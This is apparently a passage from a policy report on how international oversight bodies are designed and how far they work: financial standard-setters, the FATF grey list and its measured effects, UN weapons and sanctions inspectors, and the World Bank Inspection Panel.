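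More monitoring may not help much, because FSB officials already know which countries are late, and so do those countries. Better reports could still help a finance minister who wants to comply and needs an argument to persuade a reluctant parliament.

### The complaint about clubs

Critics say these bodies exclude most of the countries that end up applying their rules, but are too open to banks.

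The FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, chose twelve standards to promote worldwide but excluded many of the countries it wanted to adopt them. Brookings' *The Governance of the Financial Stability Board* (2016) says this exclusion undermined the effort. The Canadian finance minister Paul Martin had warned in 1999 that governments could not reasonably be expected to follow rules "forced" on them without their participation. The *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013), from the campaign coalition New Rules for Global Finance, used his argument to call for a more universal FSB.

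Both bodies have since admitted more countries. The Basel Committee began with the Group of Ten and a few neighbours. It now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from the Polish financial regulator, KNF. The FSB has members from 25 jurisdictions, ten of them emerging or developing economies. In 2012 FSB officials proposed writing regional consultative groups into its charter, and six such groups now reach another 70 jurisdictions. That still leaves about half the world's countries outside. The regional groups can comment and exchange views, but only the FSB's plenary makes decisions, and larger economies get more seats in it.

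A universal body would be fairer, but it could hardly keep the consensus rule, because with nearly 200 member governments, at least one would always object. It would have to vote, and a regulator who lost the vote would have less reason to adopt the result.

The worry about banks' influence goes back to Basel II, the 2004 standard that allowed large banks to calculate much of their capital requirement with their own models. Ranjit Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that big international banks won this concession by reaching the Committee before smaller banks and other groups understood what was at stake. Kevin Young studied the same negotiations in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) and found that the bankers had plenty of access but mixed results. The 2017 output floor partly supports Young's finding, since the Committee adopted it even though large banks disliked it,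 but by then a crisis had discredited many of the banks' models.

The usual reply to both complaints is public consultation. The Basel Committee must consult on every new standard, normally for 90 days. It publishes the responses, except those whose senders ask for confidentiality, so outsiders can see who asked for what. Large banks can pay specialists to answer a long technical paper, but most consumer groups and poor countries cannot, so open consultation may increase the banks' advantage. In the American case, the decisive lobbying took place in Washington, over the rule that would bind the banks.

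### What the regulators wanted anyway

Every FSB member adopted the 2013 capital rules, but this is weaker evidence of the Basel Committee's authority than it seems, because the Committee's members write its standards and any of them can block one. The Committee therefore issues few standards that a member seriously opposes. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states may comply well with a treaty because it requires little that they would not have done without it. After 2008 many governments wanted safer banks anyway. Switzerland, for example, made its two largest banks hold more capital than Basel III required.

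Rules that a member dislikes are a better test, and the results are mixed. The EU has kept its exemption for derivatives for more than a decade after the bad grade, and the United States has missed the deadline for the final reforms by almost four years. Regulators did make many corrections during peer reviews. Most were small, but without a review a regulator would probably have had no reason to change a technical clause.

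Countries outside the Committee have also adopted its rules, although they neither wrote them nor promised to follow them. One reason is that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank assess countries' banking supervision against principles that the Committee wrote. Another is that foreign regulators and investors view banks more favourably when they meet a familiar standard. Copying a finished rulebook also takes much less work than writing one, so a small regulator may use the Basel text mainly because it is available, without feeling any duty towards the Committee.

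## The Financial Action Task Force and the measured effect of its lists

The Basel Committee can publish a bad grade, but no bank has to treat a country differently because of it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, also has officials from different countries grade one another's rules. It then publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks abroad can use these lists to decide how closely to check a payment. Some proposals for AI oversight use the Task Force as a model.

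The Group of Seven founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) without a treaty at a summit in Paris in July 1989, according to LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*. Its first mandate lasted one year, and for three decades it could continue only if its members agreed to extend it. Bahamas Financial Services Board's *FATF Renews Mandate* (2004) reported that an eight-year extension was the longest yet. Ministers made the mandate open-ended in April 2019 (FATF, 2019). No member ever used an expiry date to close the Task Force, likely in part because it mostly put pressure on countries outside its membership.

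| Question | Financial Action Task Force |
|---|---|
| Who appoints its president? | The members, who choose an official of one of their governments for two years |
| Who pays? | The members, through annual contributions |
| Who employs the staff? | The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
| Who controls information and publication? | The country under review supplies most of the information, and the members approve the report |
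| Who can end or change the mandate? | Ministers of the member governments |

The OECD hosts the Task Force but is not its parent organization. Because the OECD has its own treaty, the Task Force's secretariat can use the OECD's staff rules and legal immunities. The secretariat is small, with 65 people in 2022 according to CNAS (2022), an American think tank. Apart from the staff contracts, almost everything depends on member governments. Judged by the five questions, the Task Force has little protection from them.

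### From a bad report to a public list

The Task Force's standards are 40 recommendations to governments, such as making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and keeping track of who really owns companies. The Task Force has about 40 members, but nine regional bodies apply the same standards, and nearly every country belongs to at least one of these groups.

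Each country undergoes a "mutual evaluation" roughly every ten years. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. A team of about five experts, volunteered by member governments, studies the country's laws and then visits for about ten working days. The members discuss the report at least 27 weeks after the visit, and in the meantime the team and the country argue over the draft. The plenary, the meeting of all members, decides the final text. The report grades the country's laws against each recommendation and, separately, how well the system works in practice.

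A country with enough bad grades goes to a review group and normally gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, the plenary can add it to one of two lists. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to an action plan with deadlines. The "blacklist" names countries that have done too little about grave weaknesses. The plenary updates both lists every February, June and October.

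Iraq's evaluation appeared in November 2024, and the Task Force put the country on the grey list in June 2026, eight years after Iraq last left the process. Its plan includes finding informal money-transfer businesses, regulating cryptocurrency firms and prosecuting more money laundering, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list*. Côte d'Ivoire joined the grey list in October 2024 and had substantially finished its plan by June 2026. Inspectors then visited to check that the reforms were working, and the plenary removed the country on 30 October, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

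FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) put 22 places on the grey list in June, including Angola, Bolivia, Monaco and Yemen. FATF removed four in October and added none, leaving 18. The blacklist has three countries. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures against two of them, Iran and North Korea, but only to check business with the third, Myanmar, more closely.

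### How the list becomes a cost

The grey list places no formal duties on banks. The Task Force says it does not call for closer checks on every customer from listed countries, and American banks, for instance, take their binding duties from American law. But regulators pass the list on to firms. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased* (2026) encouraged firms to consider the listed countries' risks, while acknowledging that the Task Force had not asked for enhanced checks. The European Commission goes further and keeps its own list of high-risk countries, with most of the names taken from the Task Force. EU law then requires banks to examine business with those countries more closely.

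Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks' compliance software sorts countries into risk categories, and that the banks typically change a country's category only when the Task Force publishes its decision. The software may then hold a payment it would previously have processed automatically until an employee checks it, which makes the payment slower and more expensive. If the customer brings in little profit, the bank may close the account, a practice known as de-risking.

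Banks in the listed country then suffer because they need foreign banks to handle payments in dollars and euros. Morse (2022), in *The Bankers' Blacklist*, argues that the domestic banks respond by lobbying their government for the laws the Task Force wants. She calls the whole mechanism "unofficial market enforcement".

Banks may not give the lists so much weight. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, wrote a 107-item questionnaire for banks to use when checking one another, and none of the questions mentions the Task Force's lists. Large banks also buy detailed data on individual customers from specialist firms, and a bank that already knows who owns a company learns much less from the company's country. The lists may matter more to banks that can't afford such data, or for customers too small to be worth investigating.

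### Effects on laws

The clearest effect of the lists is on legislation. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) compared when listed and unlisted countries criminalized terrorist financing, and found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with such laws.

Part of this result is almost automatic, because the Task Force lists countries that lack the required laws and removes them once they pass those laws. Listed countries therefore have more laws left to pass and specific instructions to pass them. But the lists are meant to work this way. It is harder to tell whether governments pass the laws because they lose money or because they fear they will.

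### Effects on money

Economists disagree about how much money listed countries lose. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, summarises earlier work by Kudrle, by Balakina and colleagues, by Collin and colleagues, and by Morse, and adds a new estimate. The table compares these with the newest study, by Lagarda and Verastegui for the Inter-American Development Bank.

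| Study | Sample | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
| Balakina and colleagues | 126 countries, 2000–2015 | No consistent effect on total bank flows, and none on inflows |
| Collin and colleagues | Payments over the SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | 7–10% fewer payments received from abroad |
| Morse | 39 countries, 2010–2015 | Bank inflows about 15–16% lower |
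| Kida and Paetzold | 81 mostly emerging economies, 2000–2017 | Capital inflows lower by 7.6% of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86 countries, 2000–2024 | Inflows lower by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

The main difficulty is that the Task Force lists countries with weak institutions, which investors may be leaving anyway. To address this, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They narrowed these down with lasso, a form of regression that drops variables that add little to the prediction. They ran it once to find variables that predict capital inflows and again to find variables that predict listing, then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets constant.

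Kida and Paetzold's estimate of 7.6% has a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5% and covers the period from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. With only one quarter on each side, the estimate drops to 4.8%. The longer window can capture the response of investors who expected the listing, but it can also capture the effects of the troubles that led to it. Kida and Paetzold note that 7.6% is a large effect. During the global financial crisis, only about a quarter of emerging economies had a larger quarterly fall. It would be surprising if a notice without legal force usually did so much damage.

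Lagarda and Verastegui get a much smaller figure from similar methods and newer data. They also looked for a sudden break in inflows when a listing was published, assuming that flows would otherwise have continued smoothly, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points of quarterly GDP. When countries left the list, inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss, possibly because a foreign bank that has closed an account has little reason to reopen it.

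Their results have a weakness, however. They find no statistically significant effect when they control only for country and quarter. The effect appears after they add other variables, including American interest rates. This is odd, because those rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the control for quarter should already account for them.

Morse's estimate depends on her sample. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2024 study by Case-Ruchala and Nance as evidence that results in this field change with the choice of countries and the definition of listing. Missing data had left only ten of 47 listed countries in Morse's main calculation. When all 47 are included, along with 88 countries that were never listed, the estimated fall in bank inflows shrinks from about 15% to about 3% and is no longer statistically significant. A newer method, which allows for countries joining the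 list at different times, also finds no significant effect. But its 95% range runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so a fall as large as the one Morse found is still possible.

Taken together, the studies suggest that incoming money to a listed country is more likely to fall moderately than to hold steady or collapse. The number of incoming payments probably falls by a larger percentage than their total value, because banks have the most reason to drop small customers.

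Governments may respond to the threat of greylisting whatever the true size of the economic harm. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University in Australia, describes how businesses and campaigners have used the prospect of that harm to press governments for reform. Governments have used the same argument to weaken domestic opposition to new laws, which gives them little reason to question high estimates.

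### The shell-company experiment

Studies of laws and capital flows can't show whether firms obey the rules. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this directly in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that set up companies for customers, in more than 180 countries. The emails came from invented consultants who wanted to register a company and keep their ownership confidential. Under the Task Force's standards, such firms should find out who the real owner is, which usually means asking for a certified copy of a passport.

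The researchers varied the emails at random. In the basic version, the consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In other versions, the consultant mentioned the Task Force's rules, offered to pay extra for confidentiality, or worked on government contracts in a very corrupt country. In the most alarming version, the consultant came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities.

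Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identification. Mentioning the Task Force had no significant effect on whether firms replied or followed the rules. Offering them extra money made them less likely to ask for certified documents. The terrorism version got fewer replies, but some firms were still willing to help. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich democracies, and American incorporation firms were among the worst.

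An email is only the first step in setting up a company, so some firms might have asked for a passport before registering one. A firm that did not reply may have been suspicious, or may have thought the message was spam. The experiment is also more than a decade old. Still, these problems can hardly explain why tax havens did better than rich democracies, because the same emails went to both.

The Task Force has spent much of its effort on tax havens, which may be why firms there were more careful. If so, the experiment reflects partly well on the Task Force. But it also means that a bank may be making a mistake if it trusts a company from a rich democracy because the country is not on a list.

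### Good laws and poor enforcement

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet a leak from HSBC's Swiss branch showed that bankers had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms that routinely broke the rules. Nershi adds that field experiments have found banks failing to screen customers properly, again with wealthy countries among the worst.

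A government that wants to leave the list quickly has good reason to start with laws, because it can write a law in months, while training investigators takes years, and outsiders can easily check that a law exists. Lagarda and Verastegui cite 2025 research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance while they bear real economic costs. Iraq's return to the list after eight years at least shows that leaving it does not prove lasting change.

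The Task Force has responded by focusing more on results. In the 2010s it began grading countries' effectiveness separately from their laws, and the round of evaluations that started in late 2025 gives effectiveness more weight. This makes the grades more meaningful, but it also makes good grades harder to earn for countries with few trained officials.

### Poor countries and charities

The Task Force and its regional bodies have rated 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries as having low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these governments have few people to investigate any kind of crime. *A War Developing Countries Cannot (Afford To) Win* (Al-Jarani) criticises the regime against terrorist financing for the burden it puts on them. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*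 (Morse, 2020) linked international financial rules to significant falls in exports, because banks became less willing to finance trade with weaker economies. Its argument covers the Basel III rules as well as the Task Force's, so it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from listing.

In October 2024 the Task Force changed its criteria to give priority to its own members, high-income countries and countries with large financial sectors. It now leaves the least developed countries alone unless they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years instead of one to improve before it considers listing them. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Task Force also agreed to tailor its assessments to countries with little capacity. These changes answer much of the criticism, though the countries already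 on the list still have to finish their plans.

The complaint from charities is harder to answer, because some governments have used the standards on terrorist financing, which cover non-profit organisations, to justify controlling their critics. In December 2020, Türkiye passed a law, citing these standards, that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials facing terrorism charges. The Task Force rewrote its recommendation on charities in 2016 and again in 2023, telling governments to restrict only charities at real risk of abuse. It also asks banks not to disrupt humanitarian aid or money that migrants send home.

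Banks have little reason to act on that request, because a regulator can fine them heavily for handling a terrorist's payment but is very unlikely to punish them for turning away an honest charity. The Task Force relies on banks' caution to make its lists effective, so it can't easily persuade them to be less cautious with charities.

### Why the United States is not on the list

No Group of Seven country has been on the grey list. The Task Force has listed some of its own members, including Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In 2014 it publicly criticised Japan for being slow to reform but did not list it, and Japan passed several of the missing laws within months.

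The most awkward case is the United States, which in 2016 received the Task Force's lowest possible grade for its rules on finding out who owns companies. This did not lead to a listing because referral depends mainly on how many bad grades a country gets, and most of the American grades were good. A poor country with many moderate weaknesses can therefore be listed, while the world's largest financial centre can stay off the list despite a gap that criminals anywhere can use.

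Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and the Task Force raised the grade in 2024. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the requirement. The plenary adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026, and the Task Force plans to publish it in December.

The plenary works by consensus, which also gives members political protection from being listed. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the Task Force to blacklist Russia. The other members suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but have never listed the country.

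### Authority and credibility

The lists give the Task Force more authority over small countries than the Basel Committee has over anyone. They also give governments more to lose from each evaluation. A government that fears being listed will hire consultants, rehearse its answers and dispute individual grades, and the officials who approve the report know that their own countries will be evaluated too. Governments might be more candid with a supervisor that only gives private advice.

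This loss of credibility is real, but it mainly affects the lists, because a country's absence from them is misleading. A bank that relies on the lists will look closely at a payment from Laos but may approve one from a Delaware company whose owner nobody has identified. The reports can still be frank, as the American grade of 2016 was, and outsiders can use them to criticise governments that will never be listed.

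Much of this damage comes from the referral rules and the members' consensus, and the Task Force could reduce it without giving up its lists. For instance, it could let a single serious weakness trigger a review if the country's financial sector is large enough. The members would have to agree to that rule, and those with the largest financial sectors would have the most to lose.

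## Inspectors created by resolution: Iraq, North Korea and the World Bank

The Financial Action Task Force's evaluators visit a country by appointment, for about ten working days, but the inspectors the United Nations Security Council sent to Iraq in 1991 could arrive at a factory without warning and destroy the weapons they found there. The Council later replaced them with a second inspectorate and also set up a panel to monitor sanctions on North Korea. The World Bank created a panel to hear complaints about its projects. The two inspectorates and two panels were all created by resolution, but they differed in who paid them, who employed their staff and how their mandates could end.

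### Iraq's first inspectors

After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991. In it, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq did so. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear weapons. The Council kept an embargo on Iraq's oil exports until Iraq complied.

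The UN had few weapons specialists of its own, so it borrowed them. An UNSCOM official recalled in an oral history for the United Nations that the commission was originally meant to run on voluntary contributions. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States gave money. France supplied protective suits and gas masks, the United Kingdom computers, the United States laboratory equipment and Germany helicopter support. Governments also provided the professional staff, and UN funds paid only for support staff. Charles Duelfer, who became UNSCOM's deputy head, was on secondment from the US State Department, he explained in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

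These borrowed inspectors achieved a great deal. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency uncovered and destroyed weapons programmes that were much more extensive than outside intelligence agencies had suspected. In 1995, the inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. That July, Iraq admitted producing biological warfare agents.

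The governments that could spare weapons specialists also had intelligence services interested in Iraq's army. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to listen to Iraqi military communications, partly through equipment it had hidden in the inspectors' monitoring system without telling UNSCOM. For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. Few governments had taken the accusation seriously, because Iraq was hiding weapons documents, but now there was evidence for it.

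By then the inspections had stopped. Iraq ended its cooperation in the autumn of 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before the United States and the United Kingdom began four days of bombing. The spying reports therefore can't explain why Iraq, which had been obstructing the inspectors since 1991, shut them out. The reports mainly damaged UNSCOM's support in the Security Council, where Russia, China and France had become unwilling to back its return.

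### The replacement

The Council asked a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim to suggest how to proceed. The panel wanted all inspectors to be UN civil servants, partly to keep governments from planting intelligence agents in the teams, according to the Arms Control Association. It also recommended that intelligence flow only from governments to the inspectors, and that the inspectors leave political comments to the Council.

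In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer who had led the International Atomic Energy Agency, became UNMOVIC's head. Under its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), most staff would be UN employees, whom Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Rice (2000) reported in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* that Blix said he wanted to avoid embarrassing Iraq but kept unannounced inspections.

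The United Nations' *UNMOVIC* explains that the inspectors' funding came from a small portion of Iraq's oil sales under the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq export oil to buy food and other civilian goods. The share was 0.8%. Iraq could not withhold it, because buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and no donor could threaten to stop contributing. But oil money had also helped to pay UNSCOM's running costs from late 1996, so this was a smaller change than it seems. UNMOVIC differed from UNSCOM mainly in its staff contracts.

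Some American observers thought the redesign had weakened the inspectors. The Washington Institute, a think tank, argued that the 1999 resolution limited UNMOVIC's independence by giving the Council a much larger role in its management. The US Department of Defense's *Weaknesses of UNMOVIC* said that experienced inspectors had left and criticised the fact that only one of the top officials was American. It conceded that the new body would be more acceptable internationally but predicted that it would be less effective for the same reason. It also warned that the United States might not share sensitive intelligence with an organisation it did not trust.

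This was a drawback of the new design, because a government has more reason to share secrets with an inspectorate if its own officials work there. In December 2002, after inspections had resumed, Blix publicly asked Western governments for more intelligence.

### Did the new contracts change the findings?

UNMOVIC worked in Iraq from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. The inspectors found a few empty chemical warheads and the Al Samoud 2, a missile that could fly further than 150 kilometres. They supervised the destruction of about seventy of these missiles. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and SIPRI's *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team* notes that the alleged stockpiles later proved not to exist.

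Blix's reports annoyed both sides. In January 2003 he told the Security Council that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February he questioned an American claim about satellite images of trucks at a weapons depot, saying the images could show routine activity. In March he said the remaining work would take months. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted a quicker conclusion and invaded that month.

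The new contracts were meant to protect this kind of conduct, and no spying scandal comparable to UNSCOM's followed. But this is weak evidence that the contracts changed the findings. By 2002 there was very little left to find, so an inspectorate with borrowed staff might have reported the same. Iraq also had a stronger reason to give inspectors access, because American and British troops were gathering on its borders. And UNSCOM's borrowed staff had got much of the substance right. The US-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production.

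Neither inspectorate could have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons left, because that would have meant ruling out small quantities of agent and a handful of missiles in a country the size of California. A government that distrusted Iraq could always say that weapons were still hidden, so the new contracts improved the inspectors' credibility more than their ability to settle the dispute.

During the search for weapons after the invasion, a British official warned that a discovery would be more credible if a laboratory outside the United States and the United Kingdom confirmed it. The two governments still refused to let UNMOVIC return to Iraq, arguing that it had no useful function after the change of government.

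### Four years without inspections

The resolution that created UNMOVIC had no expiry date, so the Council had to vote to close the commission. Russia blocked this for years. According to World Politics Review, Russia argued that UNMOVIC had never confirmed the elimination of Iraq's suspected weapons facilities and could not do so without classified American intelligence, which Washington refused to provide. The commission's staff stayed in New York, studied satellite images and wrote a history of the inspections. They also traced engines from Iraqi missiles to a scrapyard in Rotterdam.

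In June 2007 the Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate, with fourteen members in favour and Russia abstaining. By then the commission had gone more than four years without inspecting anything in Iraq. Secure funding from the oil money and an open-ended mandate had kept it in existence, but they could not guarantee access, which the occupying powers controlled.

SIPRI reports that the inspectors' success inspired several proposals for a permanent verification body under the Council. The body would have focused on weapons and their production to avoid duplicating the work of the existing inspectorates. The Council never set one up.

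### A panel that needed a new mandate every year

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's nuclear test in 2006. In June 2009, after a second test, it asked the Secretary-General to appoint a Panel of Experts to help the committee that oversaw the sanctions. The Panel eventually had eight members, including one from each of the Council's five permanent members. The UN employed them as consultants and paid them from its regular budget.

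The Panel had no right to enter North Korea. It wrote to governments and companies, examined seized cargo, studied shipping records and satellite images, and visited other countries with their consent. The Council urged all states to give the Panel information but did not require them to. The Panel reported twice a year to the sanctions committee. All fifteen Council members sat on the committee, which worked by consensus, so any one of them could delay publication. In 2018 Russia held up a report until the experts changed it.

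The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year. It did so with little trouble for over a decade, and Russia voted for renewal as late as March 2023. By the following spring, North Korea was supplying Russia with missiles and ammunition for its war in Ukraine, and the Panel was investigating the transfers. On 28 March 2024, thirteen of the fifteen Council members voted to renew the mandate and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the draft. The mandate expired on 30 April 2024, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

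Russia said that the Panel had become a tool of Western governments and relied on biased information. It had also asked the Council to set an end date for the sanctions, but the other members refused. The veto ended the Panel, which reported on violations, but the sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date. The United States could veto any attempt to lift them.

This is one of the clearest cases of a powerful member changing its mind, because the Panel's rules, budget and method of appointment were the same in 2023 and 2024. The design still affected the outcome. If the mandate had continued until the Council ended it, as UNMOVIC's did, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member to close the Panel. It could still have obstructed the experts' reports and appointments.

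The sanctions committee still exists, but Council members have struggled to agree on a chair. They were still negotiating in February 2026, according to Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), and the post was still vacant when the August forecast appeared.

### Monitoring outside the United Nations

In October 2024 eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary collective. Its members are the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Its steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025. The team has no Security Council mandate, so Russia cannot veto its work, but no government outside the group has agreed to its existence.

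The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. The team wrote that the Panel's end had left the world without an effective international mechanism for reporting violations of the sanctions. The sanctions committee probably wouldn't have published a full report on this subject, since Russia could have held it up.

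The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Korean computer workers who take jobs abroad and send their earnings home. The team found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department later put the full-year total at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

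38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) calls the team's second report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations. The team drew on open sources, submissions from member governments and intelligence from private firms. It may well have better access to information on this subject than the UN Panel had, because the participating governments have large intelligence services and many of the affected companies are in their countries. These governments may also be more willing to share secrets with each other than with a panel that included Russian and Chinese experts.

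Elsewhere its access is probably worse. Many North Korean computer workers and ships operate outside the group's member countries, in places such as China, Russia and parts of Africa and South-East Asia. The Panel could approach governments there on behalf of the Security Council, and a resolution urged them to answer. The new team can only ask as a group of foreign governments, which gives a government that wants to avoid a dispute with China or Russia an easy excuse to ignore the request.

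The team also lacks the Panel's mixed membership. When Russian and Chinese experts signed a finding, other governments could not easily dismiss it as Western propaganda. North Korea has called the new team "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Reuters' *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* (2026), but it rejected the Panel too, so this is weak evidence about the team's credibility. Better evidence would be how banks and police in non-aligned countries treat the team's reports, which nobody seems to have measured.

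### The World Bank Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments for projects such as dams and roads, which can force people off their land. In India, the Narmada Bachao Andolan, a movement of people threatened by dams on the Narmada river, campaigned against a project the Bank was financing. The Bank's executive directors, who represent its member governments, created the Inspection Panel by resolution on 22 September 1993. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) calls the Panel a political concession extracted by communities like those on the Narmada. Two law professors who helped establish the Panel write in Down To Earth's *The World Bank wants to change the way it manages complaints* that it was the first independent accountability mechanism at any international organisation. It has received complaints about projects in 56 countries.

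The World Bank (2025) rewrote the Panel's rules last year but kept most of the original design. Two or more people who live in the borrowing country and share a concern can complain, either directly or through a local representative. They must first raise the problem with the Bank's management. Their complaint must claim that the Bank broke its own policies and that this has seriously harmed them or is likely to. The Panel rejects complaints that concern only the borrowing government's conduct or the award of contracts.

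Management has 21 business days to respond to a complaint. The Panel then has another 21 to decide whether the complaint is eligible and recommend whether to investigate. The executive directors must authorise any investigation that the Panel recommends, without judging who is right, unless the complaint fails one of six technical tests. During an investigation, the Panel can question the Bank's staff and read all relevant records, but it needs the borrowing government's consent to inspect anything in the country.

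The Panel reports to the executive directors and the Bank's president. Management has six weeks to propose a plan for correcting any failures, and the Bank publishes the Panel's report within two weeks of the directors' discussion. Until then, the complainants can read the full report only in a Bank office over two working days. They must first sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may not make copies.

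The three members get unusually strong protection from management. Each serves a single five-year term. Only the executive directors can dismiss a member, and only for cause. Former Bank employees must wait two years before joining, and members can never work for the World Bank Group after they leave. A review published by Accountability Counsel (2017), which helps communities file such complaints, found that people inside and outside the Bank overwhelmingly saw the non-renewable term as the most important protection.

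The Panel's independence is weaker in its appointments and staffing. The Bank's president, who leads the management under review, nominates the members after consulting the directors. The ban on later employment at the Bank covers the members but not the Panel's roughly ten staff, who may want another job there.

The Panel's powers are also modest. It can't start an investigation on its own initiative. Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration of the World Bank Group’s* considers this a significant gap because people in repressive countries may be afraid to complain. The Panel reports on whether the Bank broke its rules but can't recommend a remedy. The World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026) found that management had acted in many cases after the Panel found violations, but a complainant told the task force that the resulting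 plan had not dealt with what mattered most to the community.

### Changes in 2020 and since

In 2017 the executive directors' committee on development effectiveness began to review the Panel's powers. Its members disagreed for so long that Devex titled its report on the outcome *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff*. In September 2020 the Bank adopted rules that let people complain up to 15 months after a loan closes (World Bank, 2020). Previously they had to complain before the loan closed and before the Bank had paid out 95% of the money, although a dam or a road may do its worst damage after that.

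The Panel also gained the right to recommend checking whether management had carried out its promises, but the directors have to approve any such check.

The third change was a mediation service. Once the directors authorise an investigation, the complainants and the borrowing government can choose to negotiate instead, for up to a year, or 18 months if both agree. If they reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its rules. Complainants may get compensation sooner this way than through an investigation. However, the Bank avoids a public finding, and other communities may lose the benefit of what the Panel would have found.

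The directors had placed the Panel and the mediation service in a new unit under a single secretary. After an external review, they changed this in January 2025 so that each body reported to them separately. The World Bank Inspection Panel's *World Bank Board Approves Changes to the Structure of the Accountability Mechanism* (2025) presented the change as strengthening the Panel's operational independence. The directors corrected the earlier structure in less than five years, and doing so would have been much harder if the founders had written it into a treaty.

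The directors can make less welcome changes just as quickly. In June 2026 the World Bank Group's boards voted to merge the Panel and the mediation service with the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which handles complaints about the Group's private-sector investments. The World Bank (2026) says the new body will report directly to the boards and its rules will not weaken existing protections, but nobody had written those rules when the boards voted. The task force had found no crisis in any of the three bodies. The Bretton Woods Project complains that the public saw the task force's final report only after the vote.

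The existing bodies are still working in the meantime. More than 50 civil society groups have asked for a role in choosing the new head. The ombudsman's rules already require such a role.

An oversight body that reports to the board is protected from management but not from the board itself. In TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), Stephanie Amoako and Megan Pearson write that the boards recently took the unprecedented step of overruling the ombudsman. Both writers argue for stronger accountability, so they are not neutral, but directors do have reasons to dislike critical findings, because they approve the World Bank Group's projects and represent the governments that borrow from it.

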